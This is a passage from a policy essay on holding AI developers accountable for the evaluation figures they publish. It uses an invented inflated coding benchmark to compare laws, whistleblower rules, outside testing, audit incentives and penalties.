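Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms New York's starting date. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which California's law does not require.

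None of the three false-statement rules would cover the invented company's coding score unless the European Commission asked for it, because a launch post about repairing software is not a statement about catastrophic risk. But if the chief executive called the model "safe" after 13 of 40 break-in attempts succeeded in the network test, California's attorney general could argue that she had misled the public about a catastrophic risk, provided that this type of attack could cause enough damage.

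The company could argue that it acted honestly, since SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who relied on a careful summary might qualify for this exemption, but one who told her staff not to give her the details would struggle to show that her statement was reasonable. The EU rule is stricter in one respect, because the Commission can fine a developer for negligent as well as intentional violations.

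All three laws impose these penalties on the developer. The EU comes closest to the British banking model in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the organisation and to giving the people responsible enough authority and resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Unlike at a British bank, no regulator approves the people chosen, so a company could still give the job to someone who cannot delay a launch.

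SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law, either to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. This protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. If a report accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that officer.

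The engineer who ran the network test would probably count as a protected employee, but the analyst with the coding table probably would not. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the analyst if she reasonably believed that the chart was illegal advertising. It is hard for a junior employee to work out which statute covers her before she sends an email. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a misleading coding chart may not be such a breach.

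### Promises and an investigation

In September 2026, the leading developers offered more than these laws require. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to accepting them regardless of what its rivals did. ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator working inside the company could read the log and ask the analyst about the 40 tasks, which an outsider with only the launch chart could not do. To make full use of this access, she needs permission to publish her findings and an employer other than the company, terms that a short pledge cannot settle. Even then, after months with a team, she may come to share its view of which exceptions are normal.

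On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Sarbanes-Oxley covers these too, but it also has personal certifications and criminal penalties. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Trump described it as "morally binding".

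Five days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the strengths and weaknesses of corporate certification.

The FTC may matter more, because it can compel companies to hand over documents. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) adds that the investigation had been under way for weeks. A safety investigation may not cover benchmark charts. If it does, the Workado case suggests the FTC will ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

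### The case for outside testers

Companies could also have outside testers run the evaluations they publish. Under one version of this proposal, a developer would give an independent organisation access to the final checkpoint at least a week before launch. The testers would run every benchmark by a standard method and publish the results on launch day, whatever they were. If the developer also wanted its own harness used, the testers would run the benchmarks both ways and report both scores.

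In the invented case, this would have removed most of the causes of the 85% figure. A tester who followed the benchmark's rules would have counted the 40 unfinished tasks as failures. The summary script would not have been used, and the analyst would have had no bonus that depended on the comparison.

Readers often can't check the figures that developers publish about themselves. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 developers, using only the information released with them, and judged 21% (about 13) to be directly verifiable. The study is a proof of concept with its own scoring system, so the exact percentage matters less than the finding that most of the claims were not directly verifiable.

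Supporters often point to car safety. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers do not have to take part, and at first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating then available, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now design cars with the ratings in mind because buyers look at them. Euro NCAP has also made its tests harder and tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods, a practice AI companies could easily copy.

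The first AI developer to accept outside testing could gain an advantage, since customers would ask its rivals why they had refused. Large buyers could speed up the adoption of outside testing by requiring independent scores before signing a contract. Outside testers could also retire a flawed benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, for every developer at once.

Financial audit is the other common comparison. Unlike a crash tester, who runs the test, an auditor checks accounts that the company has prepared. For AI, an auditor would read the logs and recalculate some of the scores. This is cheaper and can cover tests that are too secret or dangerous to hand over, but it depends much more on what the company lets the auditor see.

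### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to please it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had the regulator assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were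 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

Pollution readings are simpler than AI evaluations. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. But AI companies could adopt the same package. They could pay into a common fund, without having a seat on its board, and let the fund choose who tests each model.

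Someone also has to decide what a proper audit includes. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing" and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. Fixed rules can also become outdated, because models change so quickly that a test designed for one generation may be useless for the next. The paper proposes a permanent board to keep revising audit standards, and it calls for auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product. The board would also need protection from industry influence, since developers employ many of the people who understand the tests.

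Outside testers also make mistakes. A faulty penalty raised METR's estimates, even though METR had no model to sell. If one organisation ran every published test, one bad script could distort every company's score. Using two testers with separately written software would reduce that risk but cost roughly twice as much.

### When testers cannot reach the model

Independent testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a more basic problem because the model did not answer some of their prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Testers who used the API got a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

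Testers therefore had to decide what a refusal was worth. Vals AI, a testing company, published scores calculated in two ways:

| Test | Refused questions passed to Opus 4.8 | Refused questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. On a test of 198 questions, that is about 74 correct answers that came from Opus 4.8. Neither science score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one reflects what a customer gets from the two models together, and the lower one reflects Fable 5 with its restrictions and counts refusals as wrong answers.

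Some testers could not easily tell which model they had measured. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

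Anthropic had a reasonable safety purpose for the screening, and nothing in The Batch's account suggests that it meant to hinder testers. Still, a developer that controls access can change what an outsider measures without altering the score itself. Anthropic could also retune the screening at any time, which would make earlier results out of date. Crash testers can avoid both problems because they can buy the same car as any customer and keep it unchanged.

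An agreement between the developer and the tester could solve much of this. The developer could give approved testers an unscreened version of the model and promise not to keep their questions. The testers could then publish one score for the underlying model and another for the product. They would also need the logs, because someone who can only send prompts and read replies may never learn that the developer tried 27 versions before choosing one.

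### Proofs that check the wrong thing

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem of access with cryptographic methods, which can let a company prove a specific claim about a model, such as that it produced certain outputs, without revealing the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that these methods can undermine accountability. Designers of these methods have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a question of governance into one that a computer can check. According to the paper, some of those assumptions are mistaken, dishonest developers can exploit the gaps, and the public may come to trust a process that does not deserve it.

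Suppose the invented company publishes a valid cryptographic proof that its script, applied to the log of the coding test, gives 85%. The proof does not show that the script should have left out the unfinished tasks, that the company ran the test only once, or that customers will get the same model. A board member who hears that the score is "cryptographically verified" may be less likely to ask about any of these.

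This is a strong argument against treating a proof as sufficient, but a weaker one against using proofs at all. A method that ties a score to the released checkpoint would have shown whether a reported Llama 4 score came from the model that was released. Paris and colleagues want verification to combine technical and non-technical methods. For an evaluation figure, that means someone with the authority to ask questions still has to decide which claim needs proving.

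### Penalties for the company or for a person

Most of the cases and laws about AI punish the company, but Sarbanes-Oxley and the Senior Managers Regime also apply to individuals. The choice of whom to punish affects how people behave well before any penalty.

A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains from the false claim. A fine capped at $1 million can't deter such a company if it expects to gain more than that, even if it is certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of turnover could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, so even a one-in-ten chance of paying it would outweigh any gain below $30 million. Fines are also fairer to customers than personal penalties, since the company has the money to compensate them and benefited from the sale.

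But shareholders pay a company's fine, and the executive who set the schedule may have moved to another firm by then. A personal penalty, such as losing a year's bonus or being barred from senior jobs, could matter more to her than a fine that takes a small share of the company's profits. It will deter her only if she thinks it might happen, and the records of the SEC and the Financial Conduct Authority give executives at large firms little reason to think so.

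Personal liability can also discourage people from voicing doubts. If a chief executive faces punishment only for what she knew, she is safest knowing less, and her staff will learn to keep doubts out of their emails. The banking commission saw this in senior executives who, in words quoted by the New Statesman, "promptly donned the blindfolds". Section 906 has this weakness because it punishes knowingly false statements. Section 302 and the British duty to take reasonable steps deal with it better, because an executive who arranges not to hear bad news has failed to do what the law requires.

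The risk that people will stay silent about errors is greater at lower levels of an organisation. If a law made an analyst personally liable for an error in her table of evaluation results, she would have even more reason not to report it. Company liability puts less pressure on her, though a company facing a large fine may still look for an employee to blame.

Looking for someone to blame after a scandal produces scapegoats. If nobody has agreed beforehand who is responsible, the company can choose the least powerful plausible culprit. The British regime makes this harder by naming the responsible people in advance, limiting the choice to senior staff and having a regulator examine them. The same approach would still produce scapegoats if an AI company named its overworked evaluation lead, so the named person should be someone who can move the launch date.

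For the 85% figure, the fairest arrangement would be to fine the company and require the chief executive to show what steps she had taken to catch such errors. She would have to explain the schedule and could not defend herself by blaming the evaluation lead. The analyst would have legal protection if she reported the missing tasks, and would face her employer's ordinary disciplinary process if she did not.
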